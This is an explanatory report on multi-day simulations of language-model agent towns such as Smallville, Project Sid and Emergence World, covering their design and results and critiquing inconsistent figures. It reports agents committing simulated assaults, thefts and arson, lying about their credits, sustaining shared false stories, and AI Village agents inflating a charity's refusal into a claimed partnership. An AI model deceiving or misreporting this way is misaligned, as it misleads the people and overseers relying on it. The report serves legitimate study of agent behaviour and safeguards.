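# Long-running simulations of language-model societies without human intervention

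## What is a long-running simulation of language-model agents, and where did the method come from?

A long-running simulation of language-model agents is a computer experiment in which several AI agents share an artificial environment and act in it for days while researchers record what happens. Depending on the design, the agents can move, talk, trade, vote or steal. Researchers study how the group behaves, including whether its members cooperate, which rules they keep, and who runs out of resources and when. The method grew out of older computer models of crowds, markets and cities. It took its present form in 2023, when researchers at Stanford and Google used a language model to control all 25 inhabitants of a small simulated town.

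### One turn

The simulation consists of a short cycle that an ordinary program repeats thousands of times. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version, which runs on a platform of the same name owned by the company Emergence AI. At the start of an agent's turn, the program writes a text that gives the time, the weather, the locations of the agent and the other residents, the agent's remaining energy and money, and the contents of its memory. The program sends this text to a language model. The model returns a tool call, a line of structured text that names one action from a menu and fills in the details, such as going to the town hall. The program checks that the action is possible and changes the agent's position in a database. Agents can vote only inside the town hall, so the move makes new actions available. The next text the program writes for another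 agent lists the first agent at the town hall. The second agent may send a message, follow the first, or do something unrelated, and its choice in turn changes what the others find.

An *agent* is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. The program gives the model a situation, a memory and tools, and carries out the actions the model chooses. The *scaffold* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts (the texts sent to the model), the memory store, the tools and the schedule of turns. Some writers call it a harness; *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. A *world* is one simulated environment with its population, its rules and its current state. A *run* is one simulation of a world from its starting state to its end. Starting the same world again under the same settings gives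 a second run, which may go quite differently because chance affects the model's answers.

In an *unattended run*, no person instructs, corrects or answers the agents after the start. People still shape the run heavily through the prompts and rules they wrote, and the agents may receive information from the outside world. Emergence World, for example, feeds its agents real news and New York weather. Many long simulations don't meet this definition. One is the AI Village, which Kozobarich followed as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Its 27 agents have their own virtual computers and work on goals such as raising money for charity, and people sometimes step in to correct them. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a public simulation with a channel for human commands. Steering by people was associated with larger short-term changes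 in the agents' profiles there, which is one reason to distinguish attended from unattended runs.

### From written rules to Smallville

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, the modeller writes a rule for each member of a population, lets the members interact and looks for patterns that no rule specifies. For example, sharply divided districts can form when each simulated household moves whenever too few of its neighbours resemble it. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) surveys this tradition and the early attempts to replace the rules with a language model.

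Designers of game characters had also run into the limits of rules. As Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) recount in *Generative Agents*, characters in games like The Sims follow hand-written scripts and cannot do anything nobody scripted. Training by reward produced superhuman players of StarCraft and Dota 2, but those games have a score to maximise, unlike daily life in a town. Other researchers gave characters short-term and long-term memories and a loop of perceiving, planning and acting, close to the cycle described above, but the characters were still limited to hand-written actions. A language model can propose a fitting action for a situation no designer foresaw, because it was trained on so many descriptions of what people do.

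A language model lacks continuity. If asked at noon what a student called Klaus should do, it sends him to lunch, and if asked again at 12:30 and at one o'clock, it sends him to lunch both times. Park and colleagues built a three-part scaffold to prevent this and tried it on 25 agents in a town called Smallville, all running on a version of ChatGPT.

The *memory stream* is a time-stamped list, in plain English, of everything the agent has perceived. The list soon outgrows what a prompt can hold, so the program scores each entry and passes on only the best:

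$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

The recency score falls by 0.5 percent for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry, or about 11 percent per game day. Importance is a score from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1, and Park and colleagues set every weight α to 1.

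*Reflection* turns entries into conclusions. Whenever the importance marks of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program shows the model the latest 100 entries and asks which questions could be answered from them. It then retrieves memories for each question and stores the model's conclusions as new entries. Without this step, Klaus says he would most like to spend an hour with the dormitory neighbour he keeps passing, but with it he chooses Maria, who shares his interest in research. In *planning*, the model sketches the day in five to eight blocks, splits these into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises the plan when something happens.

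The main run lasted two game days. At the start, one agent, Isabella, intended to give a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, intended to run for mayor. By the end, without any user intervention, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. Of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from others, five attended. Of the other seven, three cited other commitments and four said in interviews that they were interested but had never planned to go. The share of possible pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. These figures come from one run. Park and colleagues planted the two intentions, as well as a crush that led one guest to invite another, but the agents' spreading of the news and attendance at the party were not planted. They also caution that describing agents as going places and doing things is shorthand and implies no human-like agency,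 which applies to all later work too.

They also tested whether the three parts mattered. After the run, they questioned the agents and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. On a rating scale that generalises the one used in chess, the full scaffold scored 29.89, human writers answering in character scored 22.95, and a version with no access to memories, reflections or plans scored 21.21. They did not run the weaker versions through the two days separately, because the runs would have drifted into different states and been difficult to compare. Instead, each weaker version answered from whatever part of the full version's memories it could access. The test therefore measured only how believably agents answer questions, and it is unknown whether a Smallville without reflection would have held its party.

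Later studies usually started from this design. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of cooperation under survival pressure, still treats it as the central example.

### Project Sid

A year and a half after Smallville, the company Altera aimed for larger simulations. In *Project Sid* (2024), it put between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. The scaffold ran each agent's talking, acting and planning modules at the same time. This made agents quick to respond, but they could also contradict themselves, for example by promising someone a pickaxe while going off to explore. Altera addressed this with a single controller that receives a summary of everything, makes the decision and passes it to the other modules.

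The results come from separate experiments. In the longest, 50 agents with distinct personalities lived together for a little over four hours and formed lasting likes and dislikes. Another experiment tested roles in 20-minute runs, using groups of 30 agents with identical personalities and the shared goal of building an efficient village. The agents took on roles such as farmer, miner and guard, and mostly kept to them, but they did not do so without the module that tracks what others are doing. A third experiment, also with 20-minute runs, placed 25 agents and three campaigners under a tax law that could be amended. The agents paid about 20 percent, as the law required. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, they then voted to lower the rate and paid 9 percent. When the experimenters froze the law, payments did not change. The team repeated each of these conditions four times.

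The most quoted experiment is the weakest. In a single run of 500 agents over two and a half hours, 20 "priests" told to spread Pastafarianism, a joke religion, made a steadily growing number of converts. An agent counted as a direct convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti", so agents who were only talking about food could be counted. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game server and left some agents unresponsive.

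Project Sid's main finding is that large groups of agents can divide up work, keep and change rules, and pass on ideas. The experimenters supplied the tax law, the voting procedure and the creed. Altera's team concedes that agents whose models learned from human writing cannot be used to show that such institutions arise from nothing.

### What counts as a day

Researchers measure the length of a run, its *horizon*, in real time, simulated time, or number of agent actions. The conversion between these measures varies by study. Smallville's two game days took several days of real time to compute. In Project Sid, 12 game days took four hours of real time, so a game day lasts 20 minutes, and the whole tax experiment fits into one. A day in the AI Village is an eight-hour session, up from two hours when the project began. Emergence World runs on New York time, which is presumably why Akkil and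 colleagues call their 15 days "real-time" in one place and "simulated" in another.

Comparisons of run length are misleading when they mix real and simulated time. Akkil and colleagues, for example, compare the 15 real-time days of Emergence World with four hours for Project Sid and "1–7" simulated days for Smallville. In real time, Smallville's run was much closer in length to Emergence World's than to Project Sid's.

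Simulated time is the easiest measure of a run's length to extend, because a designer can let the clock jump any distance between two decisions. The original Agentopia simulation had 100 agents and covered ten simulated years. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) reports three runs of a reduced version with five agents, each covering 50 to 52 simulated weeks on a graphics card for home computers. Neither figure measures how often the agents acted. Totals can also be misread when they combine several worlds. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports about 700 simulated hours, but that is the sum across ten worlds of 50 agents, and the span all ten share is 65 hours, less than three days.

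For questions about memory and gradual change, the number of actions is often the most informative of the three. An agent in the AI Village must condense its recent experience into a memory file after every 40 actions, however long those took. Agents in the same world can also age at different speeds by this measure. In the Emergence World population that mixed several models, the two agents running on Claude performed 8,168 actions and the three running on Grok 2,277, over the same 15 days. (An agent that dies early stops adding to its count.)

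### Stand-ins for people, or a subject in their own right

Research in this area has two aims, and the same study can seem to serve both. One is to use agents as stand-ins for people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) explains that experiments on real people are often expensive, slow or unethical, and that agents could be a cheap substitute for trying out a policy or watching an opinion spread. This works only if the agents behave as people would, and Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that believable dialogue does not show that they do.

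Other researchers study what the agents do, whether or not people would do the same. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) proposes a field of study for the patterns that form among AI agents, without claiming that the agents form societies in the human sense. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) also treat agent societies as a subject in their own right. They require that members have objectives they can pursue against one another, live under common rules, make their own decisions, and be numerous enough for patterns to form that no individual explains. By that standard, no valid agent society exists yet. Smallville does not meet the first and last requirements, and a world of ten agents, like those of Emergence World, would presumably be too small as well. Small worlds can still be worth studying even if one accepts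 this argument, since firms will deploy agents in small groups too.

Whether a behavior counts as an error depends on the aim of the simulation. Isabella, an agent in Smallville, received many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and rarely said no. She eventually claimed an interest in literature that was not in her character description. Park and colleagues list this as an error and suspect that it came from the training that makes chat models polite and cooperative. It is an error in a simulation of people, but it may be the most interesting result from Smallville for someone studying how chat models behave in groups.

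Unattended long runs mostly serve the second aim, but they use personas, memory streams and network measures from work on the first. They also borrow its vocabulary of crime, government and religion, which makes it easy to mistake the results for findings about people.

### Why run for so long

An agent is usually tested on one task, which has a clear criterion of success and takes minutes or hours. Companies want agents that work for weeks, among other agents that they do not control. Akkil and colleagues argue that short tests miss what matters most in that setting, because small tendencies can compound as memories accumulate and agents react to one another. They have an interest in saying so, since they are promoting a platform for long runs, but the AI Village provides a good example. During a project on global poverty, its agents offered a tool for checking benefit claims to the charity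 Heifer International and received a polite refusal, probably an automatic one. They recorded the reply as a sign of interest. By the end of the campaign they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people. An hour-long test would leave little time for an error to grow in this way. Kozobarich explains that each round of summarising tends to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts attached to it, and other agents then build on what is left.

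It is less clear how long a run needs to be. Akkil and colleagues report that their five worlds had diverged within the first week, and that the broad outcome of each was essentially fixed by then. They take this as a hint that early warning is possible, but it could equally mean that the second week added little to the broad outcome. Long runs are also expensive. Simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars in model fees, and a laboratory that spends its budget on one long run cannot spend it on several shorter ones.

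## How is a simulated society built and kept running without people?

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program that calls it has to store the state of the whole society. Emergence World's database records where each agent is, what it owns, whom it trusts and which laws are in force. The models receive only text, which the program writes from these records. The project's website shows visitors a three-dimensional town based on the same records.

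### The town and the prompt

In the project's public code repository, Akkil and colleagues describe a town on a grid of about 240 by 240 units, with homes, shops, parks, a police station, a town hall and a Victory Arch, where agents compete for money. Location matters because many tools work only in one place. For example, an agent that wants to research a question has to go to the public library first, and may meet others there. The designers can give the town new abilities by adding a building that provides them.

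Much of the prompt for each turn is fixed text shared by all agents, including guidelines, civic duties and a closing appeal to live, explore and thrive. The program adds the agent's current situation, profession, traits, relationships and unread messages, along with four meters that run from 0 to 100. The prompt also gives every other resident's rough level of wealth, which can help an agent decide whom to ask for a loan or whom to rob.

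One line names the model that drives the agent. A model told that it is Claude or Grok may act on what it has read about that model, and the design does not rule this out. The simulation in *Break my instrument before I run it* avoids the problem by using only pseudonyms for the inhabitants in every prompt. It does so because a language model used as a judge may favour text from its own family of models.

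In each turn, the model makes one tool call after another until it calls a tool that records its mood in two or three words and ends the turn. The program discards the model's closing text, so other agents hear only what an agent says through a speech tool.

### What an agent remembers

Smallville's program used a formula to choose which memories the model saw. Emergence World leaves more of this work to the agent, which Akkil and colleagues describe as having three kinds of record. The program automatically logs events, actions and dialogue in a time-stamped episodic memory, which the agent searches by calling a retrieval tool. The agent also keeps a diary, where it periodically summarizes what has happened to it. The relationship record labels each acquaintance with one of 20 types, such as collaborator, rival or best friend, and stores a level of trust, the number of past interactions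 and a reason. This saves the agent from having to work out from old conversations whether it likes somebody.

Agents also have a less conventional store called the soul, where they can write core beliefs. The prompt includes these beliefs every turn and presents them as overriding everything else in it, so an agent can effectively give itself standing instructions. Agents can also delete memories, and two agents in the same place can share memories directly through a "neural link" tool.

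These features matter for any claim that an agent changed over the 15 days. The model stays the same during a run, but the text it receives changes, and by the second week the agent has written a good part of that text.

The text also has to fit into the model's context window, the most it can take in at once. The program passes on recent conversations whole and replaces older conversations and experiences with dated summaries. Akkil and colleagues call the summarising recursive, meaning that earlier summaries go into later ones. A detail left out of one summary is gone from the prompt unless the agent stored it elsewhere or searches for it. Repeated summarising can also distort facts, as in the AI Village's story about the charity Heifer International, where a polite refusal came to be described as a large partnership.

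Akkil and colleagues left the size of the context window at each vendor's default, along with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. They describe the model as the only thing that varied between worlds, but each model came with its own settings. Two populations could therefore differ partly because the model running one of them could process more of its past at once.

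### Rules and gates

The agents have more than 120 tools in three layers. About 30 core tools, including those for moving, sending messages, planning and keeping a diary, are always available. About 40 complementary tools, including those for hugging, punching and posting on the public billboard, appear when the agent's recent reasoning suggests they are relevant. Up to 50 more depend on which building the agent is in, on an event such as an invitation, or on another agent's consent.

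If the middle layer works as Akkil and colleagues describe, an agent that is already thinking about a quarrel is more likely to have punching among its available actions.

Rules and gates limit what an agent does with these tools. A rule is a sentence in the text the model reads, and the model can disregard it. A gate is a condition that the program checks before it carries out a call. If the condition fails, the program does not carry out the call, whatever the model wrote. A tool can have both.

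| Action | What the program checks | What the text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Punch an agent | Both agents are in the same place | Assault is illegal |
| Steal credits | Both agents are in the same place | Theft is illegal |
| Set fire to a building | The agent is at the building | Arson is a crime |
| Pay an agent | The payer has credits | – |
| Recharge energy | The agent is at home | – |
| Edit a proposal | The agent is its author | – |

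Akkil and colleagues deliberately let agents use tools for punching, stealing and setting fires, though the program could have blocked these actions. They wanted to see whether agents would use the tools and how others would respond. The tool catalogue lists no automatic penalty for a crime. An agent can file a complaint with the police, but the only listed effect is to create the complaint. Punishment has to come from the other residents, who can shun the offender, retaliate or vote for a sanction.

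It is not always clear which limits are gates. Akkil and colleagues write that agents can propose and vote only in the town hall, do research only in the library and file complaints only at the police station. Yet in their catalogue of the 60 most frequently used tools, the column for such conditions is blank for all of these actions. The column may be incomplete, or the restrictions may have been weaker in practice than described. The difference affects how to interpret the town's politics, since voting from anywhere is much easier than travelling to vote. The program records every call with its context, so checking the logs could resolve the question.

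The safety argument also relies heavily on the distinction between rules and gates. Akkil and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, a prompt of limited length can bring that behaviour out. On this view, training can make misconduct rarer, but only a gate can make it impossible. They would go further than Emergence World does and require signed authorisations or machine-checked conditions before a sensitive call. Their employer, Emergence AI, does business in this area, as the title of its *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on* shows.

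The argument holds for arson, which has its own tool. It applies much less to lying, because agents lie with the same speech tool they use for greetings, and checks on place, balance or consent can't be used to distinguish the two. The study also did not compare a world with strict gates to one with only rules, so its results cannot show how much gates would have helped.

### Energy and money

Emergence World has no overall goal. Akkil and colleagues gave goals to the individual roles and relied on scarcity to keep the town moving.

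Each agent has an energy meter that falls constantly, and the agent dies when the meter reaches zero. To refill it, the agent must go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Every agent starts with three credits. New credits come from a recurring contest at the Victory Arch, where agents pitch their recent achievements and their peers vote on who deserves a grant. A pitch must include evidence, such as a blog post, a record of executed code or a change to a building, and voters may choose to award no grant.

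An agent can win credits, receive them from another agent or steal them. Gifts and thefts only move existing credits around, so the whole group depends on pitching and voting for new ones. If the agents stop pitching or stop voting, the town uses up its credits and everyone eventually dies, however generously they share.

The rules make stealing fairly convenient. A thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, which is more than three times what an agent starts with. The program then automatically moves the thief home to hide, and home is the only place where an agent can turn credits into energy. But the victim and any bystanders learn who did it.

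The other three meters measure knowledge, self-care and influence. Knowledge rises with research and experiments. Self-care falls as the agent uses its cognitive resources, and the agent restores it at home. The agent gains influence by having proposals accepted by the town hall, publishing, and asserting itself physically, with anything from a hug to a punch. The prompt lists death as a consequence only for the energy meter, but it adds an emergency notice when any meter is critically low.

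It also contains a warning that empty talk and passive watching drain energy and influence faster. Such a warning can change what agents do whether or not the program really drains them faster. The five worlds had both an energy meter and this warning, so someone who wanted to know why a town was so busy would have to separate their effects.

### How a proposal becomes law

The town starts with a constitution of five articles, which can be amended only through the town hall. Two of the articles partly conflict, because Article 2 makes silence a violation of civic duty, while Article 3 permits it and forbids stagnation.

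In the world where every agent ran on Claude, one of the first laws was an "Inaction Tax" that would redistribute credits from stagnant agents. Flora, the resource strategist, proposed it on the first day. Akkil and colleagues describe the first day's laws as spontaneous, but Flora's role description already called for taxes and an economy that punishes inaction.

An agent makes a proposal by submitting a title, a description and a category. A hidden language-model agent, the town hall administrator, then checks that the proposal is clear and does not duplicate another. It can ask the author for clarification, and it keeps the proposal's status up to date. The other residents can read and comment on the proposal before they vote, but only the author can change it.

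The constitution sets the bar at 70 percent of all agents and counts the author as a vote in favour. With $n$ agents, a proposal needs

$$\lceil 0.7\,n \rceil$$

votes, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a town of ten that is seven, so Flora needed six more. Six agents voted for the tax, it passed automatically, and the administrator marked it as implemented.

A proposal needs votes from a set share of all agents, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. (Elsewhere, Akkil and colleagues describe the vote as being among the eligible agents present, which would make laws much easier to pass. The six votes for Flora's tax fit the constitution's version.) A proposal also fails as soon as it can no longer reach the threshold, which in a full town happens with the fourth vote against. If voting closes once a proposal has passed, up to three residents may never get to vote on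 it, so near-unanimous results can hide some disagreement.

If the program counts only living agents, deaths change how many votes are needed to reach 70 percent. A town of seven needs five votes, a town of five needs four, and a town of three needs all three, because 70 percent of three is 2.1. Any one of the last three survivors can then block any proposal, when the town most needs to act.

It is less clear what the tax changed, because the published account of the vote describes it only as "implemented". The administrator can amend the constitution, register a new tool, create or remove an agent, or change important settings of the simulation. Akkil and colleagues mention inaction taxation among the subjects of the articles that this world added to its constitution. An article is text that agents can read, so no credits would be collected unless somebody also changed the program or the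 agents chose to pay.

Some outcomes do more than produce text. Akkil and colleagues describe as irreversible the creation and deletion of agents, the registration of tools and the redistribution of credits. The word fits deleting an agent better than redistributing credits, which a later vote could reverse. Votes can also change the simulation's own settings, so the five worlds had identical rules only at the start. After that, comparing the worlds partly means comparing the rules each population made for itself.

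New tools have the longest approval process. After the vote, the administrator checks whether the proposal includes working code and, if not, asks the agent to write some and attach it. The agent must also take the code to a second hidden agent for review. After that review, the administrator makes a final check and adds the tool to the registry, which lets everyone use it at the location named in the proposal. Two tools were approved across all five worlds.

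This process went wrong in the mixed world when the agents voted to create a new resident called Lux, a "metabolic auditor". The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared among the residents. The survivors still spent several days preparing for the newcomer, with a welcome protocol and an open letter. An audit tool with Lux's name did enter the registry, so the administrator may have read the proposal as a request for software, though Akkil and colleagues do not draw that connection.

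They do count one agent's talk of Lux as verified misinformation, on the grounds that no such agent exists. But if the agent spoke after the status had changed, it was repeating the town's official record.

### What still steers an unattended world

Shaastra's magazine feature *How AI agents societies evolve* describes the agents in such simulations as left without human intervention, which is how this report defines an unattended run. Hidden agents can still be involved in the residents' affairs, as the administrator was in the Lux affair. Emergence World has four of them, all language models that act only when something triggers them.

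- The *town hall administrator* screens proposals and carries out the ones that pass.
- The *news reporter* reviews each day's events and writes a newspaper, so one model's choice of what was noteworthy becomes part of the town's shared record.
- The *blog reviewer* checks every blog post for quality, length and an illustration. A post that fails earns its author no influence.
- The *code reviewer* looks for bugs and security problems in new tools and can keep any of them out of the registry.

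Akkil and colleagues list the model behind each resident but not the model behind any of these four. If one model reviewed posts in all five worlds, it may have favored those by models from its own family, a bias that *Break my instrument before I run it* uses pseudonyms to try to prevent. If each world's own model reviewed its posts, the worlds differed in their reviewers as well as their residents.

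The agents also get information about the outside world through the news and weather feeds and limited internet searches. Experimenters can use the platform to stage shocks, such as a phishing attack, a sudden shortage or an agent that sets out to deceive the others. Akkil and colleagues describe this capability but report no staged shock in the five worlds.

Technical failures also affect what happens in a world. The program sends requests to each model on its vendor's servers through an API. When a request fails, the program retries up to three times, waiting longer each time. If the retries fail too, the agent presumably loses its turn while its energy keeps falling. A vendor outage would affect every agent in a single-model world but only two or three in the mixed world.

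The schedule of turns may matter even more. Kade, the risk researcher, ran on Claude in both the all-Claude world and the mixed one, but took 1,826 actions in the first and 4,122 in the second. Akkil and colleagues do not explain the difference. Most of Kade's neighbours in the mixed world died, so perhaps each survivor got turns more often. If so, an agent's opportunities to do good or harm depended on how many others were still alive.

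The remaining possibility is that people at the company stepped in. Akkil and colleagues don't say whether anyone repaired or restarted the system or changed a prompt during the runs. The repository carries the slogan "No resets", and Akkil and colleagues write that the platform runs for weeks without losing its state. But the first is advertising and the second describes what the software can do, not what the staff did between March and April. Software this complicated often needs attention in two weeks of continuous use. Fixing a crashed server would not make the results worthless, but changing a tool or refilling an energy meter might.

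A dated log of software versions, outages and manual changes would show whether people intervened in the runs. Without one, outsiders could look for gaps in the time stamps of the agents' actions. The paper announces the release of logs for the runs it reports, but the repository listed the full tool-call data as "coming soon". Until someone checks, the claim that these worlds ran unattended rests on the company's account and the lack of any reported intervention.

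### What the design choices cost

Live information makes the town less predictable. Akkil and colleagues value this because companies will use agents in places where unexpected things happen, but it also makes runs harder to repeat. The five worlds received the same weather and news on the same schedule, so the feeds alone cannot explain why they turned out differently. However, Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, and unless those runs were simultaneous, the agents in each one read different headlines. Any difference between two such runs could then come from the model's randomness, the news, or both.

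The designers can switch off the weather and news feeds, but a better compromise might be to record two weeks of them and replay the recording in every run. Internet searches would be harder to replay because each agent makes its own queries.

The large set of tools has a similar trade-off. It leaves room for unplanned behaviour, such as proposing a new tool, but it makes inaction hard to interpret. Agents cannot see all the tools at the start, and Akkil and colleagues treat finding them as part of the test. An agent that never uses a tool may have decided against it or may never have found it. A refusal would be easy to recognise in a world with only five possible actions.

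Rich worlds are also expensive to run. Akkil and colleagues chose the cheaper "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of several vendors' models because ten agents with 120 tools make many calls over 15 days. They note that the flagship versions might behave differently.

The pressure to survive gives the agents a reason to act. Without it, a town of chat models might spend two weeks in polite conversation. But all five worlds had this pressure, so an agent that steals might do so in any world, or it might have stolen because it was about to die. Separating these causes would require a copy of each world in which energy never falls, and the study has none. The logs could partly fill this gap, because the program records balances when agents steal or recharge. Anyone with the full data could check how many thieves were short of credits.

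## What happened in the five 15-day worlds of Emergence World?

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town in parallel from late March to mid-April 2026. Every copy had the same ten characters, with the same role descriptions, map, tools and three starting credits. The characters began with no memories and no opinions of one another. In four of the copies, a single model ran all ten characters: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, Grok and Gemini ran three characters each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two each.

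The company ran each configuration several times and published figures from one run of each, which it considers representative. The table combines the paper's results with the crime totals from the company's blog post. A crime here is a punch, a theft or an arson that succeeded.

| World | Survivors | Lasted | Crimes | Proposals and votes | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | Full run | 0 | 58 proposals, 332 votes | 32 |
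| Gemini | 10 of 10 | Full run | 683 | Moderate number of both | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Full run | 352 | Most participation of the five | 15 |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | About 4 days | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Under 7 days | 2 | Some proposals, no votes | 0 |

In these figures, towns with more crime did not consistently lose more residents. The town with the most crimes kept all its residents, while a town with two crimes lost all of them. The Grok and Gemini towns both had roughly 45 crimes a day, but Gemini's total is higher because its agents survived longer.

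### The five towns

In the Claude world, the agents passed twelve measures within a day, including Flora's inaction tax, Anchor's rule that public research claims must be testable, Anvil's system of trust scores, and a market for exchanging credits. (The published excerpt shows three proposals and mentions ten more, so one of the thirteen may have passed later or failed.) This pace can't have lasted for the whole run, although Akkil and colleagues write that it did. If twelve of the 58 proposals came on the first day, only about three a day came afterwards.

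Of the 332 votes cast in two weeks, 98 percent were in favour and about seven were against. Akkil and colleagues treat an approval rate above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping. Not every proposal passed. Each needed six votes besides its author's, so the some 325 votes in favour could carry at most 54 proposals. The new constitutional articles covered subjects such as wagers and standards of evidence. No agent punched or robbed anyone or burned anything, but this town had the most confirmed lies, nearly all from agents pretending to be out of credits.

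The Gemini agents committed crimes at a nearly steady rate until the run ended. They were also sociable. They declared 43 of the 90 possible relationships between residents, more than any other population, and voluntarily gave away 1.40 credits per agent per day, against 0.81 in the peaceful Claude world. Akkil and colleagues label the outcome "shared hallucination with sustained conflict" because the agents kept up elaborate stories that the world's records do not support. In one example, from either this world or the mixed one, an agent boasted of having rewritten the credit ledger, which no tool can do.

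In the Grok world, violence broke out within hours. At 18:25 on the first day, Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, saying "Pay for that", and Anchor punched back within the minute. At 19:33 Flora threatened Anchor over unpaid taxes, and five minutes later stole Anchor's credits. Anchor called Flora a thief, demanded double the money back and threatened to put a bounty on Flora. Five of the ten agents had broken the rules by the end of the day.

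The role descriptions probably contributed to the fighting. Blackbox's includes an instruction to take what it can, and Anchor's lists physical confrontations among the ways to keep the town from growing complacent. But Claude agents with the same descriptions never hit anyone, so the descriptions alone didn't cause the fighting.

Akkil and colleagues write that violence and arson dominated the Grok world's crimes. *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, an article on the Bosnian news site Avaz, lists 106 assaults, 71 thefts and six arsons, which add up to the published total of 183. By this count, theft was much more common than arson.

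It is unclear how much crime contributed to the town's end, because the published account does not give the causes of death. Agents in Emergence World die when their energy runs out or when the town votes to remove them, so a punch cannot kill directly. But theft can take the credits a victim needs for energy, and a fire closes a building to everyone for four hours, which is dangerous for any agent who lives there. The Grok agents may also have been bad at earning credits.

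The GPT-5-mini agents died because, according to Akkil and colleagues, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. It would help to know whether they ran out of credits, which would be a failure of the group, or had credits but never went home to recharge, which would be a failure of each agent. They submitted proposals, but nobody voted on them. In the whole run, they declared one relationship and wrote 12 public posts.

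Akkil and colleagues label this outcome "dysfunction without governance", but by their definition that label applies only to an intact population, and this one was extinct. "Collapse", which they define as losing more than half of the agents before the end, fits better. It also fits the mixed world, so by that definition three of the five towns collapsed, rather than one.

The mixed world was the busiest. Its agents wrote 360 posts, gave away 4.44 credits per agent per day, and used more of the map and the tools than any other population. Lovely, the community anchor, ran on Claude. On day 12 it published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, which related each agent's aggression to its scientific output and made four predictions, with probabilities, to be scored later. Lovely also used 47 bricks to build a monument to the agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues consider such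 constructive behaviour as worth measuring as the crimes, and short tests would give it little time to appear.

Crime in the mixed world rose steeply until 8 April and then levelled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had begun to restrain itself. The shape of this curve is the starting point for their idea of normative drift, a change in an agent's respect for rules that results from the behaviour of the agents around it. In their blog post, they say that the curve flattened when seven of the agents died. Mira, one of the most frequent offenders, left after casting the deciding vote for its own removal. These losses point to a simpler explanation, since crime can fall when the worst offenders are gone even if the remaining agents behave as before.

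### Three claims and their limits

Akkil and colleagues draw three main conclusions: identical starting conditions led to very different outcomes, the differences were visible within the first week, and agents behaved differently when they shared a world with agents running on other models than when all ran on the same model.

The published runs ended differently, but it is harder to tell whether the model caused this or whether two runs with the same model would have differed as much. Akkil and colleagues write that the numbers varied between repeats while the broad course of each world stayed the same. This is the most important evidence that the model made the difference, but they give no figures for it, not even the number of repeats. They also make the stronger claim that the outcomes cluster around a few typical end states, but five worlds with five different labels can't show clustering.

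The worlds had diverged within a week, but this was partly because the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns were already dead or nearly so. The outcomes of the two more eventful worlds were harder to predict. By 4 April, the seventh date in the records, the language model that Akkil and colleagues used to screen the logs had flagged 249 actions in the Gemini world and 127 in the mixed world. Someone judging by these counts would have worried more about the Gemini world, but it kept all ten agents, while the mixed world ended with three. Akkil and colleagues report no attempt to forecast outcomes in the first week and check the forecast in the second.

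Grok agents committed fewer violations in the mixed-model world than in the all-Grok world, and one Claude agent, Kade, committed three in the mixed-model world but none in the all-Claude world. These differences are the main evidence that mixing models affected the agents' behavior.

Akkil and colleagues caution in their limitations section that the results come from one run per configuration and should be read as illustrations of what the platform can reveal. They make no statistical claims about which model is better and no causal claims about the models. They tested cheaper models rather than each vendor's flagship, and the version of Grok they used answers without a separate reasoning stage. They describe the four models as matched by cost, which is doubtful for Claude because Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, above the smaller Haiku.

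Other parts of the paper are less careful. The definition of the crime indicator makes a causal claim about the models, that a high count under identical rules is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". The discussion then recommends changing how safety certification works, but an illustration is weak evidence for such a change.

### Numbers that don't match

The total of 352 crimes for the mixed world comes from the blog post. The paper's table of violations by agent adds up to 237 (158 acts of violence or intimidation, 24 thefts and 55 arsons), about a third fewer.

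A difference in definitions could explain some of the gap. Akkil and colleagues list intimidation under public order in the project's code repository, while the paper's definition of a crime covers only punches, thefts and arson. But the smaller count already includes at least one threat, by Kade, so removing threats from it would widen the gap. The two totals may also come from different runs of the mixed world, or one of them may include failed attempts.

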